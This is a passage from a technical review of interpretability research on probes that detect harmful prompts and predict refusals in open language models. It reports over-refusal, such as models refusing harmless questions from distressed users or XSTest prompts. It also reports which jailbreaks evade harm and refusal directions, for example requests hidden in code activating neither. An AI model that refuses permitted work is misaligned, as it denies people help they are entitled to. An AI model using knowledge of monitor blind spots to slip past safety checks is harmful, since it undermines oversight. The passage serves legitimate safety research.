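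The distressed openings nevertheless moved benign requests towards refusal along the probe's direction in both models. Qwen's refusal rate on these requests rose from 6.3% to 22.9%, and Llama's from 17.2% to 21.4%. In one case, Llama explained how to write a fictional story resembling a deception when the user sounded calm, but refused and suggested seeing a mental health professional when the user sounded distressed. A harm monitor built from this probe would tend to give distressed users higher scores for the same harmless questions.

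The probe is working correctly here for Miao and colleagues' purpose, because they wanted a direction that tracks refusal, including unjustified refusal, so that they could correct it. But a high AUROC did not guarantee control over the model. Adding the probe's direction to Llama's activations raised the benign refusal rate from 17.2% to 24.0%, while adding a random direction lowered it slightly. In Qwen, the probe's direction and a random one each raised the rate to 8.9%.

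### Predicting behaviour and detecting harm

Whether refusal is a good label depends on what the probe is for. If the probe is meant to predict what the model will do, refusal is the right label, and harm would be an imperfect substitute. Gondil, for example, tested whether models can predict their own refusals, and so scored the predictions against observed refusal rates rather than assigned harm levels.

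In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) trained a probe to predict, from a model's activations on a prompt, whether the model would refuse. They instructed the model to refuse malicious requests and gave it malicious and benign prompts from WildJailbreak. The probe made a prediction only when its confidence exceeded a threshold, which they set so that at least 90% of such predictions on validation prompts were correct. It made predictions for 83% of the test prompts, and more than 90% of those predictions matched the model's behaviour. They wanted to avoid generating text when the outcome was already clear. When the probe predicts a refusal, a system could return one immediately.

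They used the same method, which does not require refusals to be about harm, on questions the model was supposed to decline because they had no known answer. The probe was confident less often, on 44% of the questions in one dataset and just over 15% in another, but more than 90% of its confident predictions were again correct.

When the goal is to detect harm, a refusal label is only a proxy. A perfect refusal predictor would block no additional harm, because the model would have refused every request it flagged. A probe trained on refusals therefore protects people only if it sometimes mispredicts refusal, flagging a harmful request that the model would have answered.

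Harmful requests that models answer can be a small share of all traffic. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) collected 41,944 replies from seven open models to about 6,000 prompts. Although 53% of the prompts were labeled malicious, only 3.66% of the replies complied with a malicious intent.

Mishra and colleagues also found that the prompt labels agreed with labels for harmful replies in only 50.46% of cases. This is weaker evidence against refusal labels than it sounds. If a model refused every malicious prompt, each would have a harmful prompt label and a safe reply label, so agreement would be just 47% even though refusal matched harm perfectly. Also, in two of the four sources, "malicious" means that the prompt contains an injection, an attempt to override the model's instructions, and a model can often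 respond safely to such a prompt without refusing.

Pooling refusals from several models could correct some of the mistakes in any one model's labels. Of the 509 prompts in their data that drew a harmful reply from at least one model, 159 did so from exactly one and only 18 from all seven. The pooled models should come from different developers, since on 43 prompts all three Gemma models gave harmful replies and no other model did. Pooling would require running more models, though, and the labels would no longer describe the probed model's own policy.

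### When annotators disagree about harm

Annotators often disagree about which prompts are harmful, so a defender of refusal labels can argue that there is no true label for refusals to miss. Agreement among the *Aegis2.0* annotators was only about 74%. For *Paved with True Intents* (2026), new annotators relabelled prompts from WildGuard's dataset and matched the original label on 72.5% of them, changing 15.2% from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe. By these figures, a model whose refusals match a dataset's labels 91% of the time agrees with them more closely than many people would, though the figures come from prompts of different difficulty.

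*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) attributes disagreement between annotators to misunderstandings of the task, ambiguous policies, and different values. In one set of conversations, each rated by 123 people, some annotators marked a reply unsafe because the user had said something harmful, although their task was to judge only the reply. Clearer instructions could fix that mistake, but they wouldn't settle a disagreement over values.

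Such disputes are a weakness of dataset labels, and they limit how accurate any harm probe can appear. They don't make the model's policy correct, because its refusals come from training on human or machine judgements about safety, which are open to the same disputes. The developer has already settled those disputes in one way, and a refusal label doesn't show which cases were contested. With several annotators per prompt, a researcher can at least see where they disagree and use the share of votes as a graded label.

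Adding annotators can also correct mistakes that more replies from the same model cannot. If three annotators are each right 85% of the time and make independent errors, their majority vote is right about 94% of the time. Real annotators share some misunderstandings and values, so the gain is usually smaller. But sampling the same model 20 times only measures its policy more precisely. If Qwen regularly refuses harmless questions from distressed users, sampling more replies will make those wrong labels more consistent and so easier for the probe to learn.

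## The case that harmfulness and refusal are separate inside the model

A probe can learn a model's mistaken refusals only if the activations contain some sign of a coming refusal beyond the harmfulness of the request. Zhao and colleagues make the most detailed case that such a sign exists. They studied three open chat models, Llama 2 Chat 7B, Llama 3 Instruct 8B and Qwen2 Instruct 7B, and argue that each represents harmfulness and refusal separately. If they are right, a model can refuse a request it represents as harmless or answer one it represents as harmful.

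The researchers first left out the closing tokens that the chat template normally adds after a request, and the models refused fewer harmful requests from AdvBench. The refusal rate fell from 100% to 85.3% for Llama 2, from 96% to 58.9% for Llama 3 and from 98% to 81.3% for Qwen2. This is weak evidence on its own, because a model without those tokens may continue the user's message, which doesn't count as a refusal. But it suggested that part of the refusal forms after the request has ended, so they compared the activations at the last instruction token with those at the last template token.

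### Which prompts have similar activations

At each layer l and token t, they averaged the activations of refused harmful prompts to get one centre, μ_RH, and those of answered benign prompts to get another, μ_AB. They then gave every other prompt a clustering score:

s(l, t) = cos(h(l, t), μ_RH(l, t)) − cos(h(l, t), μ_AB(l, t))

Here cos is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. A positive score means the prompt is closer to the refused harmful prompts.

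The dataset label and the refusal label agree on every prompt used for the centres, so the test depends on the other two pools:

| Pool | Score if activations group by harmfulness | Score if activations group by refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Answered harmful | Positive | Negative |
| Refused benign | Negative | Positive |

The refused benign prompts came from XSTest. Llama 3 refused one that asks how to "strangle options" to make money, although a strangle is an options trading strategy. At the last instruction token, the average scores in all three models matched the harmfulness column at nearly every layer. At the last template token, they matched the refusal column from early layers in Llama 3 and Qwen2, but only in later layers in Llama 2. Zhao and colleagues also tested the neighbouring tokens, and only the last instruction token gave the harmfulness pattern for both pools in all three models.

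They acknowledge that the threshold of zero is a convention. Suppose refused harmful prompts scored +0.30 on average and answered benign ones −0.10. A pool that averaged +0.05 would count as harmful, even though it is closer to the benign average. But answered harmful prompts score above refused benign ones at the last instruction token and below them at the last template token. A badly placed threshold can't explain this reversal, because moving the threshold doesn't change the scores.

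A more serious problem is that some of the change between token positions could come from different prompts. According to an appendix, Zhao and colleagues looked for answered harmful prompts separately for each position. For the last instruction token, they could use prompts that a model answered when the template tokens were removed, including many from AdvBench and JailbreakBench, which also supplied the refused harmful prompts. With the full template, the models refused almost all the prompts from those two datasets, so for the last template token Zhao and colleagues also used SORRY-Bench, whose milder categories models often answer. Different prompts don't explain the refused benign result as easily, because the XSTest prompts moved from the benign side to the refused side between two nearby tokens.

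They also detected refusals by matching phrases. Any refusals this missed would be counted in the answered harmful pool and pull it towards the refused harmful centre at both tokens. That could exaggerate the result at the last instruction token but would have weakened the result at the last template token.

### Two scores for each prompt

To compare the two properties within a single prompt, Zhao and colleagues averaged the clustering score over all L layers, once at each position:

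Δ_harm = (1/L) Σ s(l, last instruction token)

Δ_refuse = (1/L) Σ s(l, last template token)

The paper calls these scores the model's beliefs about harmfulness and refusal. In Llama 2, the two scores rose and fell together across harmful prompts that the model refused and benign prompts that it answered. Benign prompts that it refused had clearly negative harmfulness scores. Many, but not all, of the harmful prompts that it answered had positive harmfulness scores. The model may have failed to represent the rest as harmful, and if so, no choice of labels could help a probe detect their harmfulness.

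Δ_harm measures whether a prompt's activations resemble those of certain harmful prompts. The resemblance could come from topic or phrasing, so the score is not enough to establish a "belief" about harm. To argue that the activations represent harm, Zhao and colleagues had to change them and see what the model did.

### Two directions that both cause refusal

The researchers computed two difference-in-means directions at each layer. The harmfulness direction is the mean activation for harmful prompts minus the mean for harmless ones, taken at the last instruction token. The refusal direction is the mean for refused prompts minus the mean for answered ones, taken at the last template token. The harmful examples for both were mainly AdvBench and JailbreakBench requests that the model refused, so the two directions differ mostly in token position and hardly at all in labels.

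In Llama 2, the harmfulness and refusal directions had an average cosine similarity of about 0.1, or an angle of about 84 degrees. By comparison, the activations of held-out refused prompts had an average similarity of 0.57 with the refusal direction, and those of answered prompts averaged −0.14.

A low cosine doesn't prove that the directions represent different concepts. A model could represent one concept by different vectors at different tokens, and the last template token mostly carries preparation for the reply. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) shows the effect of position in GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. The harm direction at the instruction token had a cosine of only 0.16 with the refusal direction further downstream, but the cosine was 0.977 when both directions came from the instruction token. It was that high because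 the harmful and refused prompts largely overlapped, which is the problem described earlier with filtered labels.

Steering harmless requests didn't settle the question either. Adding the harmfulness direction made Llama 3 refuse up to 94% of them, at layer 9, and adding the refusal direction made it refuse all of them, at layer 11. In Llama 2 and Qwen2, the harmfulness direction caused far fewer refusals than the refusal direction did. Since both directions make a model refuse more, the harmfulness direction could just be a weaker refusal direction.

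### The reply-inversion task

Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a task in which the two explanations predict opposite answers. They put each request after the words "User wants to" and asked the model whether the prompt could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" if the prompt could cause harm and "No" otherwise. "No" resembles the start of a refusal, but here it means that the request is harmless.

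| Request | Change to the activations | Answer without steering | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Add harmfulness direction | No | Moves to "Certainly" |
| Harmless | Add refusal direction | No | Mostly stays "No" |
| Harmless | Subtract refusal direction | No | Tends towards "Certainly" |
| Harmful | Subtract harmfulness direction | Certainly | Moves to "No" |
| Harmful | Subtract refusal direction | Certainly | Mostly stays "Certainly" |

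This is causal evidence because only the activations change, not the text, so the added vector must have changed the answer. If the harmfulness direction only promoted refusal words, adding it would make "No" more likely, but it produced "Certainly". The third row is the most informative about the refusal direction. If that direction represented harm, subtracting it would make a harmless request seem even safer, and the answer would remain "No". Instead the answer moved towards "Certainly", which fits a direction that promotes negative replies.

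The comparison between the directions is not quite fair, though. Zhao and colleagues applied the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question, but applied the refusal direction to every input token, including the template, because it had almost no effect when added to the instruction alone. Applied this widely, the refusal direction could affect the answer word directly, without first changing any judgement of the request. They also reworded the question for Llama 3, because smaller models sometimes responded to the original request instead of the question. And answering "No" to a question is different from declining to help, so the task is better evidence of which words the refusal direction promotes than of a decision to refuse.

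Reblitz-Richardson repeated the harmfulness half of the experiment. Steering along a harm direction flipped 33% of replies from Qwen2.5 14B and 23% from Llama 3.1 8B. A second test on the Llama model used vectors of matched length and a random direction for comparison. In that test, the harm direction flipped none of the replies and pushed them towards "safe". The causal evidence is therefore good for the Qwen models and less certain for Llama 3.1.

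### Latent Guard on the two difficult pools

Zhao and colleagues turned the harm score into a detector called Latent Guard, which flags a prompt if Δ_harm is positive. It needs only the centres of 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. They compared it with Llama Guard 3 8B, a version of Meta's safety classifier. The table gives the accuracy on the prompts where each model's refusals were wrong:

| Model | Detector | Refused benign | Answered harmful | Average of the two |
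|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | Latent Guard | 100.0% | 93.9% | 97.0% |
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | Llama Guard 3 | 84.4% | 45.5% | 65.0% |
| Llama 3 Instruct 8B | Latent Guard | 78.5% | 59.3% | 68.9% |
| Llama 3 Instruct 8B | Llama Guard 3 | 50.0% | 37.3% | 43.7% |
| Qwen2 Instruct 7B | Latent Guard | 91.6% | 54.6% | 73.1% |
| Qwen2 Instruct 7B | Llama Guard 3 | 50.0% | 59.4% | 54.7% |

A perfect refusal predictor would score 0% in both pools, since it would flag every refused benign prompt and pass every answered harmful one. Latent Guard must therefore be using something other than the refusal decision. The average of the two scores is the fairest measure of harm detection, because a detector that flagged everything would score 100% on answered harmful prompts and 0% on refused benign ones. On average, Latent Guard is excellent on Llama 2 and only moderately good on the two newer models.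 It missed nearly half of Qwen2's answered harmful prompts, a worse result than Llama Guard 3's.

The test also suited Latent Guard, whose harmless examples included XSTest prompts that the model had answered, which are benign questions containing alarming words. For this application, Zhao and colleagues also added either some harmful prompts that the model had answered or some SORRY-Bench prompts that it had refused, because this improved accuracy. The answered harmful prompts in the test also came from SORRY-Bench.

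Latent Guard did worse on ToxicChat, a collection of real user messages. The Qwen2 version caught 34.0% of unsafe messages and the Llama 3 version 31.7%, compared with 47.2% for Llama Guard 3, and both also flagged more of the safe messages than Llama Guard 3 did. The Llama 2 version caught 72.7% of unsafe messages but recognised only 35.3% of the safe ones as safe. Results on jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's refusals, were uneven. On Qwen2, Latent Guard detected 75.0% of successful jailbreaks that used persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. It detected only 53.5% of those that used a fixed prompt template, compared with 91.4% for Llama Guard 3.

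Zhao and colleagues concluded in their conference abstract that models' understanding of harmfulness is more robust than their refusal decisions. In the revised paper, they say only that the two "may be decoupled" and describe the work as an existence proof. The revised wording fits the evidence better, given the ToxicChat figures.

### Evidence from other models

That study tested three small models that Meta and Alibaba released in 2023 and 2024. Later papers cover more models and mostly find some separation between harmfulness and refusal, but they differ on where in the network it appears.

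*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) computed harmfulness and refusal directions from 300 harmful AdvBench requests and 300 harmless requests from UltraChat, a collection of ordinary conversations. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two directions were most similar around layer 12 of 32 and moved apart between layers 20 and 28. A harm probe and a refusal probe could therefore be nearly the same classifier at one layer of this model and quite different fifteen layers later. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the cosine similarity between the directions stayed between 0.05 and 0.17 across most of the network. The paper is inconsistent about Qwen, however, because its comparison of five model families lists Qwen and Mistral as having the most overlap between the directions before the reply begins, and Llama and Gemma as having the clearest separation.

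Chua and colleagues also compared successful jailbreaks at layer 27 of Llama 3.1. Prompts that gave the model an unrestricted persona (DAN) activated the harmfulness direction but suppressed the refusal direction, as Zhao and colleagues would predict. Requests hidden in code (CodeAttack) activated neither. Requests that another model had reworded (PAIR) activated the refusal direction and suppressed the harmfulness direction, yet Llama answered them. This last result fits poorly with the view that the refusal direction shows what the model is about to do, because a probe along that direction would have predicted refusals.

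Other work separates harmfulness and refusal by layer. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) studied a multilingual mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its sub-networks. The change in activations that accompanied refusal was largest in the late layers. At every layer, it was nearly perpendicular to the harm direction, with a cosine of at most 0.10. But the harm signal was weak. Even at the best layer, the averages for harmful and harmless prompts were 0.95 standard deviations apart, which would give an AUROC of only about 0.75 if both groups were normally distributed. In GPT-OSS-20B, Reblitz-Richardson measured a gap of 5.01 standard deviations, enough for almost perfect separation.

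*The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) extends the comparison to attacks spread over several messages. In most settings, directions from the instruction tokens separated harmful from harmless conversations better than directions from the tokens after the instruction did.

Harmfulness and refusal can have separate representations and still influence each other. Reblitz-Richardson took pairs of harmful and harmless requests with similar wording, copied part of the model's activations on one request into its run on the other, and measured how much of the full effect on refusal carried over. In OLMo-3 7B, a fully open model, copying only the harm direction carried over about a third of the effect, and copying a broader set of 16 moral directions carried over no more. In Llama 3.1 8B, the harm direction carried over 59% and the broader set 85%. So harmfulness contributes to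 refusal in both models, but by different amounts, and other information contributes too. A refusal label from Llama may therefore reflect moral content that one from OLMo does not.

### How labels and token position combine

If Zhao and colleagues are right, knowing how someone labelled a probe's training data isn't enough to tell what the probe detects. In the earlier example with two coordinates, the larger one determined what a probe learned from filtered labels. Their results suggest that harmfulness is the larger one at the last instruction token and refusal at the last template token. That gives these predictions:

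| Labels | Probe at the last instruction token | Probe at the last template token |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered | Mostly harmfulness | Mostly refusal |
| Dataset labels, all four pools | Harmfulness | Harmfulness, if the activations still contain it |
| Refusal labels, all four pools | Harmfulness, plus any early sign of the model's mistakes | Refusal |

The bottom right cell describes the most common way to build a refusal probe. Both the labels and the token position there favour a probe that reads refusal. The refusal coordinate is large and predicts the labels almost perfectly, so giving weight to harmfulness would only add errors on benign prompts the model refused and harmful prompts it answered. At the last instruction token, the refusal coordinate may be so small that noise hides it, and harmfulness would then be the best available predictor of the same labels.

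The last template token still contains information about harm. *SafeDepth* (2026), which studies models that skip some layers to save computation, trained probes on harm labels at the final input token. The best probe, at layer 16, had an AUROC of 0.946. In two cases where that probe strongly identified a prompt as harmful, a single later decision to run or skip a layer determined whether the model's reply was safe. Howard and colleagues distinguished ten categories of harm from the same token, with an average AUROC of 0.937, compared with 0.497 for shuffled labels. However, they used only harmful prompts, and the first layer already reached 0.903, so much of what they detected may be topic rather than harm. Both results suggest that harm labels can produce a harm probe even at a position where refusal is prominent.

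Moving a refusal-trained probe to an earlier token is a less reliable remedy. At the end of the user's turn, the probe that Miao and colleagues trained on Llama 3.1's refusals could already predict many of the model's mistakes.

Refusal also doesn't always depend most on the last template token. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) trained twelve one-billion-parameter models on the same data, varying only the random seeds. For each model they chose a layer and template token much as Arditi and colleagues had, though in five models they had to drop the limit on side effects. They chose the first of the seven template tokens in seven models and the last in only two. A researcher who reuses a position that worked in another model could therefore end up with a different mixture of harm and refusal.

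The vector at the last instruction token also reflects which token it is. AdvBench requests usually end without a full stop, while Alpaca instructions usually end with one, so a probe or direction that compares the two datasets at this token could pick up the punctuation. The reply-inversion results suggest that punctuation is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since adding a punctuation signal should not make a harmless request seem harmful. Punctuation could still raise a probe's accuracy on held-out prompts from the same two datasets.

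### Training that ties the two directions together

If refusals are poor labels because harmfulness and refusal can come apart, one response is to train the model so that they come apart less often. HARC, which stands for Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling, is a fine-tuning method that tries to do this. Let p_harm be the cosine between a prompt's activations at the last instruction token and the harmfulness direction, and p_ref the cosine between its activations at the last template token and the refusal direction. At the chosen layers, the method adds these penalties:

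for a harmful prompt: max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

for a harmless prompt: max(0, p_harm) + max(0, p_ref)

With the margin m at 0.5, a harmful prompt with p_harm = 0.6 and p_ref = 0.1 gets a penalty of 0.4, entirely because p_ref is below the margin. No term compares the two cosines directly, but they become linked because the same dataset label pushes both up or both down. Chua and colleagues apply similar penalties to the first 32 tokens of the reply, because in both models the activations often marked content as harmful while the model was writing it, even when they hadn't marked the prompt. Two other terms train the model to write refusals to harmful prompts and to keep its replies to harmless ones close to the original.

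After training, the two directions were more similar in the chosen layers, and the models' refusals were more accurate. Across four kinds of jailbreak, the average success rate fell from 43.0% to 9.2% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 63.2% to 13.3% for Qwen 2.5 7B. Over-refusal on XSTest also fell, from 10.9% to 3.5% for Llama and from 9.1% to 2.6% for Qwen, whereas ordinary fine-tuning on the same data raised it to 23.9% and 33.9%.

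Chua and colleagues did not train probes on refusal labels, but their figures give a rough estimate of how much HARC would improve those labels. If a set had equal numbers of these jailbreaks and benign XSTest prompts, and every failed jailbreak counted as a refusal, the refusal labels would match the dataset labels on 73% of prompts for the original Llama model and 94% after HARC. For Qwen, agreement would rise from 64% to 92%.

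This improvement wouldn't save the work of labelling harm, because HARC needs harmful and harmless examples for its own training. A researcher who has those could train the probe on them directly. The improved labels would also come from a model that answers fewer harmful requests, so a probe would have fewer of those answers to catch.

After training, CodeAttack still succeeded 29% of the time on Llama and 34% on Qwen. Its prompts had activated neither the harmfulness direction nor the refusal direction before training, so the penalties had little signal to amplify. A probe trained on the model's refusals would learn to label these prompts harmless, and a probe along the harmfulness direction would probably miss them too. Tying the two directions together also gives up an advantage of keeping them separate, because a harm signal that remains when refusal fails can serve as an independent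 check on the model.

### Several kinds of harm

A model may represent harmfulness with several directions rather than one. Zhao and colleagues computed separate harmfulness and refusal directions for each risk category in CatQA, a dataset of harmful questions. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for the hate, harassment and violence category had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with the harmfulness directions for the other categories. The same comparison for refusal directions gave 0.89, so the refusal directions looked much more alike across categories than the harmfulness directions did.

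These differences affected behaviour in the reply-inversion task. Subtracting the hate direction from hateful requests made Qwen2 answer "No" every time. Subtracting the adult-content direction did the same, but the political-campaigning direction worked on only 32% of requests, and the average of all the category directions worked on 52%. A single harm direction can therefore be a poor substitute for the one that fits a particular request.

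Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion in *Death by a Thousand Directions*. They trained 55 linear probes on Llama 3.1 8B, one for each subcategory of harm, and found that a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the variation among the probes' weights at almost every layer. This would suggest that harm is close to one-dimensional, but each probe contrasted ten harmful prompts with ten Alpaca prompts, so the weights may be similar partly because every probe learned what makes Alpaca prompts distinctive. The probes were 90% accurate on similar test prompts but only 65% on new datasets. After a probe's direction was removed, a new probe trained on what was left was also highly accurate, so one direction did not hold all of the information.

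In *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) used more closely matched harmful and harmless prompts. In one pair, both prompts request a plan for a hidden indoor growing operation, one for cannabis and the other for heirloom tomatoes. The two prompts have nearly the same words and end with the same punctuation, which removes the most obvious difference between datasets. For each of 11 harm categories in three models, the researchers computed a harm direction at the last instruction token and subtracted the part it shared with a general harm direction. They then added the remainder to the models' activations on harmless requests.

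Some of these remainders changed the models' judgements of harm a lot, and the ranking of the categories was similar in all three models. Their effects on refusal were less consistent. In Qwen2.5 7B, the remainder for hate, harassment and violence raised the share of harmless requests judged harmful by 60.6 percentage points but caused refusals in 1.0% of cases. The remainder for illegal activity raised that share by 5.1 points but caused refusals in 7.1% of cases. Across categories, the two effects still tended to rise together, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.94. This is among the best evidence that judging a request harmful and refusing it are different operations, because it comes from matched prompts and uses the same steering vectors for both measurements.

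A probe has only one weight vector, so the mix of categories in its training data determines which kinds of harm it detects well. With refusal labels, that mix also depends on the model's policy. A category that the model usually answers contributes mostly negative examples, however many of its prompts the researcher collects. With harm labels, adding examples of a poorly detected category can improve its detection. On a moderation dataset from OpenAI, Latent Guard on Qwen2 caught 21.5% of sexual content before Zhao and colleagues added about 50 examples of that category to its harmful centre, and 94.1% afterward. The test covered only harmful content, so it could not show whether the added examples also made the detector flag more benign prompts.

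## The case that the probe reads the wording of the prompt

A probe could separate refused prompts from answered ones by their wording alone, without detecting harmfulness or a coming refusal. Wang and colleagues make the most direct case for this. Their probes used dataset labels, but the argument also applies to refusal labels, because refused prompts tend to contain alarming words and familiar harmful phrasing.

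### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar prompts

Wang and colleagues took activations from seven chat models with 4 to 72 billion parameters and trained support vector machines on them, another method for finding a boundary between two classes. When the training and test prompts came from the same pair of datasets, one harmful and one benign, accuracy was above 98%. They then trained probes on Alpaca and one harmful collection and tested them on datasets the probes had not seen. HarmBench and AdvBench contain only harmful prompts, and Dolly contains only benign ones. The table gives a selection of the accuracies:

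| Model | Harmful training set | Familiar data | HarmBench | AdvBench | Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 89.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 7.5% | 15.2% | 94.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.5% | 29.0% | 41.7% | 86.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6% | 30.5% | 43.4% | 84.0% |

An accuracy near zero means the probe classified almost every harmful prompt as benign, which is stranger than an accuracy near 50%. The form of the prompts may explain some of this. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca consists mostly of instructions such as "Give three tips for staying healthy". The harmful requests in AdvBench are also mostly instructions. A probe that distinguished questions from instructions would do very well on the training datasets and then classify AdvBench as benign. That can't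 be the whole explanation, because Dolly also contains many questions and the probes still classified most of it as benign.

The drops may also overstate how much worse the probes became at separating harmful prompts from harmless ones. A probe that ranked every HarmBench prompt above every Dolly prompt could still score 0% on HarmBench if all its scores fell below the threshold. Tsatsos found that thresholds transfer poorly between datasets. Thresholds that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench, although the same probes ranked OR-Bench prompts better than chance.

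Not all probes fail on these datasets. The probes in *Before the Last Token* (2026) also used the final token's activations, yet they detected at least 99.2% of AdvBench prompts and 96.2% of HarmBench prompts without training on either dataset. The failure that Wang and colleagues measured therefore depends on their training prompts and isn't a general property of final-token probes.

### What word counts can do

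Wang and colleagues compared their probes with Naive Bayes, a classifier that uses only the number of times each word or short phrase appears. For each class c, it computes

log P(c) + Σ n(w) · log P(w | c)

where n(w) is the number of times w appears in the prompt and P(w | c) is how common w is in training prompts of that class. It then picks the class with the larger total. On familiar datasets, its accuracy ranged from 84% to 100% and was usually above 95%, close to the probes' accuracy.

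The datasets make it easy for a probe to rely on the wording of the prompt. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, found that classifiers using only word counts reached an AUROC between 0.70 and 1.00 on each of 14 publicly available safety datasets. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), similar classifiers reached 0.90 to 0.98 on toxicity and jailbreak detection. When all the harmful prompts come from one collection and all the benign ones from another, a probe can also succeed by recognising the collection. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) acknowledges this about its own probe, whose training data included AdvBench.

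Similar accuracy doesn't settle what the probes detected. That requires prompts on which wording and harm point in opposite directions.

### The same sentence with harmless words

Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite harmful prompts by replacing the dangerous words while keeping the grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A harm detector should classify the new prompts as benign, but the probes did so for only 8% to 37% of them. Their accuracy was 63 to 91 percentage points lower than on the original data.

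GPT-4o then paraphrased the harmless sentences to change their phrasing while keeping their meaning, and most of the accuracy returned. These are the results for AdvBench, with Alpaca as the benign training set:

| Model | Original prompts | Harmless words, same phrasing | Harmless words, new phrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
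| Qwen2.5 14B | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |

This is the best evidence in the paper that the probes relied on wording. The Llama probe flagged 79% of these sentences, and neither harmfulness nor a coming refusal can easily explain that, since a chat model has little reason to refuse a question about bread. Vocabulary can't fully explain it either, because the alarming words were gone.

But almost every training prompt phrased like AdvBench was harmful, so a probe could reliably predict the label from phrasing. The experiment shows what a probe learns from such data, but not whether the activations also represent harm. GPT-4o was also instructed to choose replacements that looked or sounded like the original words, such as "book" for "bomb", which may have left some odd sentences and some traces of the harmful ones.

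Other comparisons in the paper also suggest that the probes read wording rather than refusal. Probes at the first layer, where the model has done little more than look up the tokens, were 94% to 98% accurate on familiar data and 23% to 33% accurate on AdvBench. Probes at the last layer were better on AdvBench, at 34% to 43%, but failed in much the same way. Probes on base models, which have had no chat or safety training, scored 33% to 47% on AdvBench, so the failure does not require a learned habit of refusing.

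The models did much better than the probes when Wang and colleagues asked them whether prompts were safe. Three models classified 96.5% to 100% of the prompts correctly on each of four datasets. The models could evidently tell these datasets apart without any training on them, and the probes had not learned to use whatever made that possible.

### False alarms on XSTest

The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest, such as the question about killing a Python process. Wang and colleagues attribute this to trigger words. Refusal is another possible cause, because chat models refuse some of these prompts. The probes used the last token at the last layer. If Zhao and colleagues are right that refusal is the more prominent signal just before the reply, the probes could have learned to detect refusal even from dataset labels.

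Refusal is unlikely to be the main cause of the false alarms, because there are too many of them. Chua and colleagues measured an over-refusal rate of 10.9% on XSTest for Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models that Wang and colleagues used. If a probe flagged 40% of the safe prompts, including every one that the model refused, then at least 29% of the safe prompts would be flagged even though the model answered them. This doesn't rule out refusal entirely, because a probe might respond to a tendency to refuse that was too weak to produce a refusal.

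Tests on base models provide a second check. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models, using XSTest's safe and unsafe labels. The probes flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench's benign but harmful-sounding prompts, but at most 3% of ordinary Alpaca instructions. Base models can sometimes refuse too, but a chat model's trained refusals could not have caused these false alarms. Tsatsos concludes that the probes partly detect the appearance of harm.

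### How much of refusal is in the text

A model's activations on a prompt depend only on the text and the model's weights, so anyone with both could compute any information the activations contain about a coming refusal. It is therefore useful to compare how well a simple text classifier and an equally simple classifier on the activations predict refusals.

*I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2023) was an early attempt to predict ChatGPT's refusals from the prompt alone. Reuter and Schulze sent ChatGPT questions from Quora, including many that Quora had marked as insincere, meaning intended to shock or make a statement. They labelled the replies to about 1,000 questions by hand and used a classifier to label 10,000 more for training. BERT, a small language model from Google, predicted the hand labels with 75.9% accuracy, and logistic regression on words and short phrases reached 73.9%.

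Those figures are less impressive than they look. ChatGPT complied with 93% of the sincere questions and 53% of the insincere ones. With 400 sincere and 600 insincere questions in the sample, always predicting compliance would be right about

0.4 × 93% + 0.6 × 53% = 69%

of the time. BERT therefore added about seven percentage points. Reuter and Schulze also used a broad definition of refusal, which included replies that redirected the question or contradicted its premise, and those may be harder to predict than a plain "I cannot".

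Among the words with the largest weights, "Trump", "muslims", "girls" and "stupid" predicted refusal, while "what are" predicted compliance. A probe trained on these refusals could have learned to classify questions about certain groups and people as harmful.

More recent work explains how models come to refuse because of particular words. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) trained models on replies that opened with a stock refusal statement only when the request contained a chosen keyword. Each model later complied less often with requests containing its keyword. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) used GPT-4o to remove the explicitly harmful parts of harmful training requests, then studied the ordinary wording that remained. Models' activations on benign requests were closer to their activations on this remaining wording when they refused the request than when they accepted it. *Which Words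 a Model Fears* (2026) measures how much each individual word contributes to refusal.

A probe that gives high weights to words that help cause refusals can predict refusals well and still detect harm poorly.

### Grammar and content

Wording includes grammar as well as vocabulary. In May 2026, a researcher working alone tested how strongly a refusal direction responds to whether a sentence is a command or a statement. The researcher derived the direction from 15 pairs of opening phrases, one from a refusal and one from a compliant reply, such as "I can't" and "Of course". Each of the 20 test sets had four sentences, a command and a statement about a harmful topic and a command and a statement about a harmless one. For example, the commands might be to write a tutorial on making a bomb or a candle, and the statements might say what bombs or candles are.

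The analysis compared the two factors by partial eta squared:

partial η² = SS(effect) / (SS(effect) + SS(error))

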